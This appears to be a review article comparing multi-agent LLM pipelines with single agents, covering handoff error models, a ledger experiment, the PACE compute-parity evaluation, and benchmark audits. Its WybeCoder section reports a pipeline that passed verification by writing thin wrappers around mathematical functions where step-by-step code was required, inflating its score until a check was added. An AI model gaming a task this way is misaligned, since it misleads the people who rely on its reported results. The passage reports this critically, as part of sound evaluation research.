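| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Chance that all 100 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 19 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |

When each agent handles five transactions, splitting the task also becomes the better choice at 8 transactions instead of 22. The formula for L* applies only to agents that take one step each.

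One-step agents make sense when handoffs lose almost no accuracy, as in MAKER, where each call received the complete position of the puzzle. Tasks this long need nearly perfect handoffs, because losing even 0.001 in accuracy at each of a million handoffs would make success practically impossible, however accurate the moves themselves were.

If a model's error rate levels off as its context grows, each handoff may add more errors than the shorter context prevents on any single step, in which case agents that take one step each never outperform a single agent. Giving each agent more steps may still help, because the agent needs only one handoff but benefits from the shorter context at every step. In one case that Anchan and Sen calculated, one-step agents never beat the single agent, but two-step agents did so on every task of 28 steps or more. If accuracy is steady up to some length and then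 drops, the best plan is to let each agent continue until it approaches that length.

### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen then tested the model on computer-generated ledgers, using gpt-oss-20b at a low reasoning setting. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000, which gpt-oss-20b had to update after every deposit, withdrawal or fee. Some transactions released an earlier hold or reversed an earlier payment that was identified only by a number, so gpt-oss-20b had to recover the amount from three to twelve steps back.

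The single agent worked through the ledger in one growing conversation. In the divided system, each agent handled five transactions and wrote the next agent a note listing the balance, all open holds and the amounts of the last twelve transactions. Both systems processed the same 100 ledgers at each ledger length.

The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the harm done by handoffs, the researchers used 100 other ledgers and had the model do the same five transactions twice, once with the full history and once from a note. The model made mistakes on 5.2% of transactions with the history and 2.0% with the note, not counting percentage fees, which come out wrong whenever the balance is already wrong. After adjusting for the shorter context, the researchers estimated that the note did a small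 amount of harm, about 0.036 per handoff, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could be zero.

They used these measurements to predict how often each system would get every amount right (again excluding the fees) and carry the balance correctly across every handoff.

| Transactions | Predicted: one agent / divided | Observed: one agent / divided | Exact final balance: one agent / divided |
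|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% / 61% | 50% / 69% | 49% / 64% |
| 50 | 1% / 27% | 6% / 24% | 4% / 18% |
| 100 | 0% / 7% | 0% / 11% | 0% / 10% |

Splitting the task worked better at every length, and every prediction was within nine points of the result. This suggests the model can predict results as well as explain them afterward, although the researchers settled the details of the analysis only after all the runs were complete.

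The experiment did not test the predicted crossover at 10 transactions (plausible range 6 to 27), because the shortest ledgers had 20. A better test would include ledgers short enough for the single agent to win.

The two systems had the same token limit for each transaction, but the notes did not count toward it. At 20 transactions the divided system generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent, so extra computation might explain some of its lead there. At 100 transactions the two systems generated almost the same number of tokens, and the divided system read only a tenth as much text, because the single agent had to reread its whole history at every step.

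The task also made handoffs unusually easy. The researchers knew that no transaction referred back more than twelve steps, so they asked for notes that covered exactly the last twelve. Someone dividing an unfamiliar job would not know how far back the notes had to reach. The researchers also did not test a single agent that wrote the same notes but kept its history, so some of the benefit may have come from restating the important facts.

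The work is a preprint, and the ledger results come from one small model. But Anchan and Sen cite a case with a larger model, in which an expert-designed split of the task greatly improved GPT-5's results on investors' transactions embedded in long price tables.

### Three ways to lose information in a long document

In the ledger, each agent continues the work of the last. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the split-and-merge approach to long documents, in which worker models each process part of the document and a manager model combines their results.

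Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list. One worker gets 1, 2 and 9, and another gets 4, 6 and 7. If each reports the second-smallest number in its own piece, the manager receives 2 and 6 and cannot tell that 2 is the answer. Xu and colleagues call this loss task noise, because even a perfect manager with perfect workers could not recover the answer from what the workers were asked to report. Asking for the two smallest numbers in each piece removes the problem. If the manager receives 1, 2, 4 and 6 but picks the wrong number, the error is aggregator noise. If a worker overlooks a number in its piece, the error is model noise.

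Each kind of noise leaves some fraction of the achievable score, and the fractions multiply. If dividing the task preserves 95% of the score, and the workers' step and the manager's step each preserve 90%, the pipeline gets about 77% of the achievable score.

Xu and colleagues prove that splitting a long enough text gives a lower loss than processing it in a single call, if the single call's loss grows faster than in proportion to the text's length and the loss per piece stays below some limit. The result depends largely on these assumptions, but they can hold, as in the ledger model. There, the error rate at each step rises steadily with length, so the single agent's total loss grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

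The experiments used texts of 128,000 tokens and models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Splitting the text made little difference for looking up one value in a list, because each model call could do that reliably anyway. It helped with finding numbers, answering questions and writing summaries. In some cases, a weaker model working on pieces beat GPT-4o reading everything at once. But splitting hurt performance on identifying a masked character in a script, where the clues were spread across many scenes. Overlapping the pieces by 1,000 tokens helped little.

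For answering questions, the best piece size was 32,000 tokens with GPT-4o-mini and 16,000 with Llama. Smaller pieces were generally better for summaries. Trying each size on five documents was usually enough to find one close to the best. Testing on three documents led to a choice of 2,000 tokens for Llama, which lowered its score from 0.63 to 0.55. Newer models handle long texts better, so this method of choosing a size is likely to remain useful for longer than the sizes themselves.

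### What goes wrong at a handoff

A single number for the loss from handoffs doesn't show the different ways information gets lost. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied records of more than 1,600 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. They identified 14 kinds of failure from 150 of the runs, then used a language model to label the larger collection. The failures fall into three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results.

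Most handoff failures belong to the misalignment group. *LumiMAS* (2025) defines several of them. An agent may withhold information that another needs, or may ignore information it receives. A conversation may restart and lose its earlier content, or the work may drift from its original goal. In the ledger example, an agent could leave an open hold out of its note, or the next agent could overlook a hold that the note mentions. Either error produces a wrong balance, but a longer note would help only with the first.

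Poor checking lets errors pass from one stage to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that estimated probabilities in stages. In one case, the later stages did not check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the pipeline reported a confident probability anyway. A single agent can make the same mistake, but its context at least contains whatever evidence was found.

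Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argue that better models alone will not eliminate these failures, because a badly organized group can fail even if its members are capable. That is plausible for missing instructions and missing checks, but less certain for ignored messages, which a more capable model might read properly. The study used GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all well behind current models, so it can't show how many of the failures remain. Counting failures also doesn't show whether one agent would have done better on the same tasks, and deciding whether to split a task requires that comparison.

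### Longer contexts and fresh starts

As models lose less accuracy on long texts, splitting should become worthwhile only for longer tasks. If the error added by each token in the ledger example fell by half and each handoff added as much error as before, the crossover for one-step agents would move from 22 transactions to 42. The best number of transactions per agent would rise from about 4.5 to 6.3. Better models might also write and read notes more reliably, and if the error from each handoff also fell by half, the crossover would stay at 22. Anchan and Sen predict that single agents will become more competitive as long-context performance improves, but they have not tested this across models.

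The benefit of a short context also doesn't require a second agent. In the ledger experiment, every "agent" was the same model in a fresh conversation, so one could describe the same calls as a single agent that wrote itself a note and cleared its history after every five transactions. Anchan and Sen point out that a method by Sun and colleagues similarly removes completed parts of a job from a single agent's context. In their model, this has the same advantage as handing each part to a new agent, and the same drawback, because the agent loses access to whatever its note left out.

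Separate agents can still save time when the parts are independent, since they can work simultaneously. When each part depends on the one before, as in the ledger, even that advantage disappears. An agent that clears its context could also keep the old text in a file and search it when a note leaves something out, much as Zhang and colleagues' recursive system stored its input outside the prompt. That could reduce the information lost in the handoff, provided the agent notices that something is missing.

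## Comparing a pipeline fairly with a single model

Many papers that introduce a pipeline compare it with one call to the same model. A debate among five agents over two rounds makes ten calls, and half of those calls include other agents' answers as well as the question. If the debate scores higher than one call, the discussion may have helped, or the extra computation may account for the entire gain.

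### Separating computing from coordination

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a method for telling these apart, called Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation (PACE). It starts from an identity. Let p_A be the pipeline's accuracy and p_G the accuracy of one call. Let f(B) be the best accuracy that any arrangement without messages between threads could reach on the pipeline's budget B. Then

p_A − p_G = [p_A − f(B)] + [f(B) − p_G].

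The second bracket is the compute part, which is what the budget could have achieved without communication. The first bracket is the coordination part, which is negative if the budget would have helped more when used for extra samples or longer thinking.

Nobody knows f(B), because nobody can try every arrangement. Researchers instead use a measured baseline, such as a vote, which can't be better than f(B) if it stays within the budget. The measured coordination part is therefore at least as high as the true one. In the debates that Choi and colleagues ran, the average gain was 4.5 points. With the vote over first answers as the baseline, this splits into 7.6 points for computing and −3.1 for coordination, so the true coordination part is −3.1 points or lower.

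### Six kinds of resource

A budget isn't a single number. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that a comparison should record:

- thinking tokens
- total tokens, both input and output, across all calls
- money
- time
- samples, meaning independent attempts at the task
- uses of outside tools and verifiers, such as search engines or tests that run code

There is no natural way to convert one of these resources into another, so PACE compares them one at a time. Two systems with equal thinking tokens can differ greatly in total tokens, because agents in a debate reread the question and one another's answers. Tools can matter more than either token count. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found few results in favour of multi-agent systems. In one of them, the multi-agent system scored 96.5% against 57.0%, but the two sides had different tools.

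Researchers should choose which resources to match before they see any results. Otherwise they can pick the one that makes their system look best.

### Which baseline supports which claim

Matching all six resources exactly is practically impossible, but it is also unnecessary. If a vote scores as well as a debate and uses no more of any matched resource, that rules out a gain from coordination, even if the vote used far less. Allowing more resources for voting could not lower the best accuracy it can achieve, because the extra could be left unused.

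To show that coordination helped, a pipeline has to beat a baseline that uses at least as much compute. If a debate beats a vote among independent answers that used less compute, a larger vote might have beaten the debate. Even if the debate beats a vote that used the same amount, some other method in which the models don't exchange messages might do better. If a pipeline loses to a baseline that used more compute, the comparison doesn't show whether coordination helped or hurt.

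The rule concerns true accuracies, which a test only estimates. On a test of 100 questions, a two-point lead could easily be chance, so anyone applying the rule first needs a margin of error for the measured difference.

### How many answers one debate is worth

To match total tokens, one has to know how many single answers cost as much as a debate. Suppose a question takes c tokens and an answer takes ℓ, so one sample costs c + ℓ. With K agents and T rounds, there are KT calls, which cost KT(c + ℓ) before counting the messages. In each round after the first, every agent also reads K − 1 answers from the previous round. This adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives

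k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ) is the answer's share of a sample's tokens.

For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, k is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20, so a fair comparison by total tokens is between this debate and a vote over 20 separate answers. A vote over five answers uses only a quarter of the debate's tokens. If that vote wins, it can rule out a gain from debate, but if it loses, it can't confirm one, because the debate's extra tokens could explain the difference.

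The number of samples equivalent to the debate depends heavily on r. If the prompt is a 200,000-token annual report and the answers are 1,000 tokens long, rereading the answers adds almost nothing by comparison, and the debate is equivalent to about 10 samples. If a short question gets very long answers, the number is nearly 30. At r = 0.5, a third round raises it from 20 to 35, or 52.5 if every prompt were to repeat all messages from earlier rounds.

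Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this kind of baseline on 250 MMLU-Pro questions with five copies of Llama 3.1-8B. Three rounds of debate used about 19,600 tokens per question, as many as 22 single answers, and scored 56.7%. A vote over 16 answers used about 14,000 tokens and scored 58.1%. The margin of error for the difference ran from 6.5 points in the vote's favour to 3.5 in the debate's, so the test doesn't show that debate is worse, but it makes a large advantage for debate unlikely. A two-layer Mixture-of-Agents system did clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below a vote with an equal token budget.

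The first-round answers in every debate are separate samples, so voting on them also gives a baseline without further sampling. On these questions, stopping after the first round and voting would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error.

### Nine studies under one set of rules

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then collected 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies and sorted the comparisons by the kind of baseline.

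| Baseline | Comparisons | Average lead of the multi-agent system (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 358 | −3.2 |
| Several samples | 360 | −5.1 |
| A matched resource or shared limit | 114 | −1.2 |

The multi-agent systems did worse on average, even when compared with a single call. The rows cover different mixes of studies, and only two studies contributed to the last row, so its smaller deficit doesn't mean that matching resources helps multi-agent systems.

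The effect of changing the baseline is clearer in studies that reported results for both a single call and several samples from one model. In 318 such comparisons, the multi-agent system beat the single call 123 times, but in 53 of those it did not beat the sampled baseline. Most of those 53 leads over the single call were small enough to be due to chance.

Multi-agent systems failed to beat the two stronger kinds of baseline in 74% of comparisons. In all eight studies in that group, they did worse than the baseline on average. The ninth study compared systems using graphs of accuracy against cost, and multi-agent systems came out two points ahead, based on two configurations.

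These figures describe nine papers and shouldn't be taken as the average for the whole literature. Six of the nine were designed as sceptical audits, and one supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Whether all eight averages agree in sign also depends on how Tran and Kiela's sequential system is classified. It counts as one long thread under PACE's own definition, and leaving it out moves their average from −0.7 points to +0.2.

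Papers that introduce a system have the opposite bias. A method by Ke and colleagues led the baselines its designers chose by 8.9 points, but trailed by 2.4 points in a later audit. This can happen without bad faith, because designers spend months improving their own system and usually much less time on the baselines.

### Pipelines that design themselves

One of the nine studies, *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested six frameworks that design the pipeline as well as run it. Some use practice questions to search for a good design in advance, and others assemble a new team of agents for each question. MAS-Zero, for example, has a model combine four ready-made blocks in different ways: step-by-step reasoning, self-consistency, self-criticism and debate. A verifier then chooses among the resulting answers.

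The baseline was a vote over five reasoned answers from one model. The researchers ran both the pipeline and the baseline with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model gpt-oss-120b. The benchmarks covered graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, software repairs (SWE-bench Lite) and searches through a large set of documents (BrowseComp-Plus).

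The vote usually scored higher than the multi-agent systems, often for less than a tenth of the cost. A better model also helped more than a better arrangement. GPT-5 with a five-way vote beat the most elaborate frameworks running on GPT-4o, using less than half the tokens. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's analysis, the multi-agent systems in this study were on average 0.7 points behind one call and 4.1 points behind the vote. However, the analysis used maximum values for the vote, which favours it.

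When Jwalapuram and colleagues examined the generated pipelines, they found that many of the supposedly specialized agents did the same job. Many of the designs amounted to several attempts and a vote, with some extra steps. A hand-built pipeline did much better on a task about investors that the researchers had designed to be split into parts, so their criticism applies to automated design and not to every pipeline.

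On the mathematics questions, however, the frameworks brought significant gains with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a model has to be capable enough to make use of a complicated arrangement. Results from two models on one benchmark are too little evidence to establish this, but they are a reason not to assume that results with weaker models carry over to stronger ones.

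The cost figures also need some care, because they include the search for a design. The search would add very little to the cost per question if the design were used for a million questions, but a benchmark has only a few hundred.

### A planner and a critic in a simulated house

A vote is a natural baseline for questions with short answers, but it is harder to use when an agent has to act. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a team of three agents with a single agent on 134 tasks from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. In the team, a planner set short goals, an executor chose each action, and a critic commented when the executor got stuck. The small model Qwen2.5-7B played all three roles. The single agent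 was the executor alone.

Both systems first improved their prompts. The model read records of its attempts and rewrote its instructions, and a program kept each revision that did not lower the success rate on practice tasks. The single agent went first, and the team could make no more calls than the single agent had used.

| System | Tasks completed (%) | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, original instructions | 65.7 | 18.7 |
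| Single agent, improved instructions | 75.4 | 18.0 |
| Team, improved instructions | 76.9 | 32.2 |

Better instructions helped, but the team's further lead over the single agent was only two tasks. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent didn't, and the single agent solved seven that the team didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The "equal inference cost" in the title applies only to the improvement period. On the test, the team made 1.8 times as many calls as the single agent, so its small lead doesn't show that coordination helped.

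In a second experiment, the team got as many practice attempts as the single agent, which allowed the team two to three times as many calls. Both systems completed 73.9% of the tasks. The single agent did equally well with a smaller allowance of calls, which counts against a gain from using the team. However, the single agent's score was 1.5 points lower than in the first experiment, a drop as large as the team's lead in that experiment. With 134 tasks, the second experiment could miss a true difference of several points in either direction.

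Dylan and colleagues found that the planner changed the executor's chosen action in 14% of the cases where it produced a message, and the critic in 41%. These measurements contradict their conclusion that the planner and critic never changed the executor's decision. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the changes did not noticeably increase the number of completed tasks. A single 7-billion-parameter model played every role, so the planner and critic may have had little to add, and the experiment can't show how a team with a stronger planner would perform.

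### Where teams gained and where they lost

The best evidence in favour of teams comes from tasks that agents can research in parallel. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. In an independent team, several agents work separately and a program joins their outputs. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, one of which was unavailable for two of the benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations.

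| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | Best kind of team (%) | Change, worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | −19% to +2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2 | 51.1 | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | −70% to −39% |

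The last column gives relative changes, so the 81% gain on financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change over all the benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

Records of the runs help explain the extremes. In the financial tasks, one agent could look through news and regulation while a second read company filings and a third considered the effect on operations. A single agent had to research these topics one at a time and often covered too few of them. The Minecraft tasks required a short series of dependent steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although finding the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

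Even on financial analysis, much of the gain did not require agents to exchange messages. The independent team scored about 55%, a relative improvement of 57% over the single agent. This was a gain of roughly 20 percentage points, compared with 28 for the centralized team. The orchestrator's work or the closer division of labour may account for the remaining eight points.

Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but they matched only the maximum total number of iterations. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while the independent team took 11.4, the centralized team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. The teams' losses on Minecraft are still convincing, because the single agent got better results with less work. The teams' gains in finance are large, but they don't yet meet PACE's condition for crediting coordination, because the single agent did less work there too. Running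 several single agents and having a model choose the best report would be a useful further test.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that would predict when a team is worth trying. They fitted a statistical model to all 260 configurations and found that extra agents helped less where the single agent was already doing well. In the fitted equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

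0.040 − 0.236 · P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from its average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, additional agents tend to lower performance.

The threshold is less exact than it looks. The 0.040 has a margin of error from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be much higher or lower. When the researchers accounted for similarities among results on the same benchmark, the interaction behind the threshold was no longer statistically significant. The averages in the table don't follow the rule neatly either. The best team gained a little on office tasks, where the single agent scored 63%, and almost nothing on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored 34%.

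On software repairs and command-line tasks, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Each combination had only 20 tasks, however, so the scores were uncertain by about 20 points either way. In the journal version of the paper, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle. That seems about right, because an engineer can use it to decide what to try first but still has to test that choice.

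The full statistical model explained 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations held out from the fitting. A version that used only the capability of the language model, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little to predictions of the score. The full model was better at ranking, and picked the best of the five designs in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. These cases came from benchmarks used in the fitting. Predicting success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark was much harder.

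### Anthropic's research system

Companies that sell these systems have also found that much of the benefit comes from using more computation. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and sends subagents to search different parts of it at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal evaluation.

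The engineers then found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. The engineers also estimated that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about four times as many.

The 80% measures how closely token use and performance rose and fell together, so it isn't the compute part in PACE's identity. An agent that finds a promising lead may both use more tokens and succeed more often. The figure also comes from a different test than the 90.2%. Still, the engineers themselves concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem.

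Anthropic also gives a reason why a single agent might not be able to use those tokens as effectively. Each subagent has its own context window, so together they can take in more than a single agent could. If a single agent stops improving when its context is full, giving it four times the token budget won't help. But several single agents could split the same budget, each doing a complete research run in its own context, and Anthropic compared its system with just one agent working alone.

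### What equal budgets leave out

Matching a pipeline and a baseline on one resource usually leaves them unmatched on others. For example, the debate that used as many tokens as 20 separate answers would cost less than those answers if the provider charged five times as much for an output token as for an input token. (This ratio is invented, but output tokens usually do cost more.) With questions and answers of 1,000 tokens each, one answer costs as much as 6,000 input tokens. The debate's ten calls cost as much as 60,000 input tokens, and reading 20 messages adds 20,000, for a total of 80,000. Twenty separate answers cost 120,000. A baseline with equal tokens is therefore 50% more expensive than the debate, and a baseline with equal cost gets only 13 answers.

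The methods rank differently again when compared by time. The 20 separate answers can all run at once and take about as long as one. The debate needs two consecutive rounds. A single call with reasoning as long as all 20 answers combined would take far longer than either. Someone waiting for a reply may be happy to pay for parallel calls that look wasteful when only tokens are counted.

Searching for a good pipeline also uses resources, and if researchers try 20 designs and report the best, that design will probably look better than it is. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search in which none of the 20 designs had any real advantage. Ignoring the search led to a false claim of a gain 24.6% of the time. A nested evaluation, which keeps the choice of design separate from the final test, reduced this to 2.0%.

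Some users have little reason to care about equal budgets. A company looking for a serious flaw in its software may want the system most likely to find it, even at 15 times the cost. A pipeline that beats the best affordable single agent is then worth having, whatever the source of its advantage. But the company should still check whether a single agent with more samples or longer thinking would do as well for the same money. The most useful evidence is a curve for each system showing its accuracy at several budgets, because the system that does better on a small budget may do worse on a large one, and a comparison at a single budget can't show that.

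### What to report

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's paper ends with a reporting card of seven fields. Researchers report the baseline and what was matched, all six resources for both systems, and a token count that includes system prompts and repeated messages. They also report how the two budgets compare and the difference in accuracy, with a margin of error. The last fields are for the test conditions, such as which evidence, tools and models each side had, and the resources used in any search for a design, including designs that failed. If researchers didn't measure a resource, they should mark it as unknown instead of estimating it.

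Most of this fits in a short paragraph, such as this one for an invented result: "Five copies of one model debated 500 questions for two rounds and scored 71%. A vote over 20 separate answers from the same model used the same total tokens and scored 72%. The difference, debate minus vote, was −1 point, with a 95% interval from −4 to +2. The vote cost 50% more and took half as long. Neither system had tools. We tried three debate prompts on other questions before choosing this one, and we did not count thinking tokens separately."

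## What pipelines show about capability

A fair comparison can show that a pipeline works better than a single call on the same budget, but not where the ability came from. Suppose a pipeline multiplies two twelve-digit numbers correctly and a single call to the same model doesn't. Perhaps the model already had the ability, because 3 in 100 single calls get the right product and the pipeline selected one of those. Perhaps the model can do it only with a calculator, which the pipeline provides. Or perhaps an engineer wrote out the procedure for long multiplication, so the model only had to multiply single digits.

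### Where the ability came from

Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform as well as it can. They also distinguish model capability (what a model can do in a call) from system capability (what the whole pipeline can do). Different evidence supports each of the three explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model had the ability, and the pipeline elicited it | The model sometimes succeeds alone when it gets more attempts, more thinking time or a better general prompt. The pipeline contains nothing specific to the task. |
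| Only the system has the ability | Single calls keep failing even on large budgets. The success disappears without a certain tool, memory or exchange of messages, which the model itself decides how to use. |
| The designer supplied the missing part | The success disappears when the model has to plan the steps itself. A single call does better when its prompt includes the designer's plan. |

The explanations can all be partly true of the same pipeline. Distinguishing them matters most when someone wants to apply the result to another task. An elicited ability is likely to carry over to similar problems, but a plan written for one kind of problem may be useless for another.

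### The investor task

The investor task built by Jwalapuram and colleagues, called SMFR, is the best case for examining these explanations in detail. A program generated its 588 problems from real share prices. Each problem gives 30 days of prices for several companies, some of them irrelevant, and a list of trades by two to six investors. Every investor has one unfinished trade in the same company's shares. The solver must work out which investor could have completed that trade first (or last) and still reached a given overall profit or loss.

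In the published example, George has sold 64 Nvidia shares at $184.84 and has yet to buy them. His other trades cost about $52,627 and made a profit of $957, and he needs an overall profit of 1%. The highest price b that he can pay per share satisfies

957 + 64 × (184.84 − b) = 0.01 × (52,627 + 64b),

where the left side is his total profit and the right side is 1% of his total cost. This gives b = $189.67, and Nvidia was cheap enough on 29 December. Michael can pay at most $181.82, so his first possible date is 20 January. Kevin can pay at most $165.97, and the price never fell that low. The answer is George.

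In the expert-designed pipeline, one model call turns the question into a structured list of investors, targets and the rule for choosing a winner. For each investor, a second kind of call finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third does the calculation using only those extracts. An ordinary Python program starts the calls, passes the results along and handles the investors in parallel. It also makes the final comparison to determine the winner, without a model call.

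| Model | One call (%) | Vote over five (%) | Expert pipeline (%) | Cost of vote | Cost of pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 22.1 | 22.6 | $170 | $245 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.9 | 26.1 | 36.1 | $15 | $5 |
| GPT-5 | 48.5 | 57.0 | 96.5 | $478 | $555 |

With GPT-5, the pipeline cost only 16% more than the vote, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain of almost 40 points. GPT-5 did all the searching and arithmetic in the pipeline, which shows that it could do each part almost perfectly. But people divided the task, and ordinary code coordinated the parts and made the comparison.

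Frameworks that design pipelines automatically did not find a comparable solution. The best reached about 63% with GPT-5, and another scored 34% at a cost of more than $9,000. But most of these frameworks only arrange ready-made blocks, so their failure doesn't show that GPT-5 couldn't have planned the division if asked.

Two further tests would help show where the pipeline's gain comes from. One is a single call with the expert's steps written in the prompt. If that scored nearly as well as the pipeline, GPT-5 would need the plan but not the separate calls. The other is a single agent with a Python interpreter and no plan, which would show how much of the gain comes from code. The experiment used GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, and a higher setting might have narrowed the gap.

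### The competence floor

The same pipeline barely changed GPT-4o's score. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute this to persistent errors in retrieval and calculation, and see it as further support for their idea that a model needs a minimum level of competence before a pipeline can help it.

A calculation shows how such a floor can arise. Suppose a problem with four investors takes nine calls, one to read the question and two for each investor, and all nine have to be right. If each call is right 99.6% of the time, the pipeline solves 96% of the problems. At 90% per call it solves 39%, and at 80% it solves 13%. Dividing the task therefore helps most when the model is very reliable on the parts.

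Given the number of investors in each problem, naming one at random would be right about 25% of the time. GPT-4o scored 22.1% and 22.6%, so there is little evidence that it solved any of the problems, with or without the pipeline. GPT-OSS-120B was also close to chance with the vote, but clearly above chance with the pipeline.

The floor depends on the pipeline as well as the model. A weaker model would probably have succeeded if the designer had given the arithmetic to Python and used a vote across several calls for each extraction. MAKER used a similar method to complete a million moves with a small model, splitting the task into tiny steps and voting on each. But lowering the floor this way shifts part of the task from the model to the designer.

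### A division that suits one model and not another

Capable models don't always benefit when somebody else divides the task for them. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had models write programs and proofs that the programs were correct, and Lean checked the proofs. In the simpler design, an agent worked on the whole problem, read Lean's error messages and tried again. In the divided design, software split the proof into separate claims and gave each to a different agent. An agent that judged its claim unprovable could ask for a change to the program, and finished proofs that still applied carried over to the new version.

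| Solved (%) | Verina: whole problem | Verina: divided | Clever: whole problem | Clever: divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 57.7 | 32.8 | 34.2 |
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 46.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3 | 51.9 | 59.6 | 41.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 57.8 |

Only Gemini 3 Pro did better with the divided design, by about two points on one benchmark and one on the other. The divided design also allowed up to 1,024 turns per problem instead of 512. Because the extra turns could account for Gemini's small gain, it is weak evidence that division helped. The other three models did worse even with the extra turns, which is fairly strong evidence that division hurt them. Competence alone doesn't explain which models did worse, since Claude 4.5 Opus was the strongest model and was among them.

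On harder algorithms, the researchers supplied part of the solution. The models failed to write and verify Heapsort, a method of sorting a list, as a single problem. Gloeckle and colleagues then split it by hand into three routines and specified what each had to do. Claude 4.5 Opus still had to write the code and hundreds of lines of proof, and it completed and verified all three routines using 357 agents. The researchers split two other sorting methods, Quicksort and Mergesort, in the same way, but the hardest routine of each remained unverified.

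Their work also shows that a pipeline can succeed by solving an easier task than the one intended. In an early run, the divided design solved 75.1% of the Verina problems with GPT-5. Many of its programs were thin wrappers around a mathematical function, although the task called for step-by-step code. After the researchers added a model call to reject such programs, the score fell to 51.9%.

### Records set by pipelines

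Some pipelines have reached or exceeded the best results of their time. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) presents a pipeline for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires full proofs. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system tested on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) presents a system for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

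| Pipeline | Test | Model without the pipeline | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang | Olympiad, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4%, GPT-5 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems with each model |
| Huang and Yang | University contest, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 57.7% | 94.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 19% | 48% |
| Land | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 52.9% | 72.9% |

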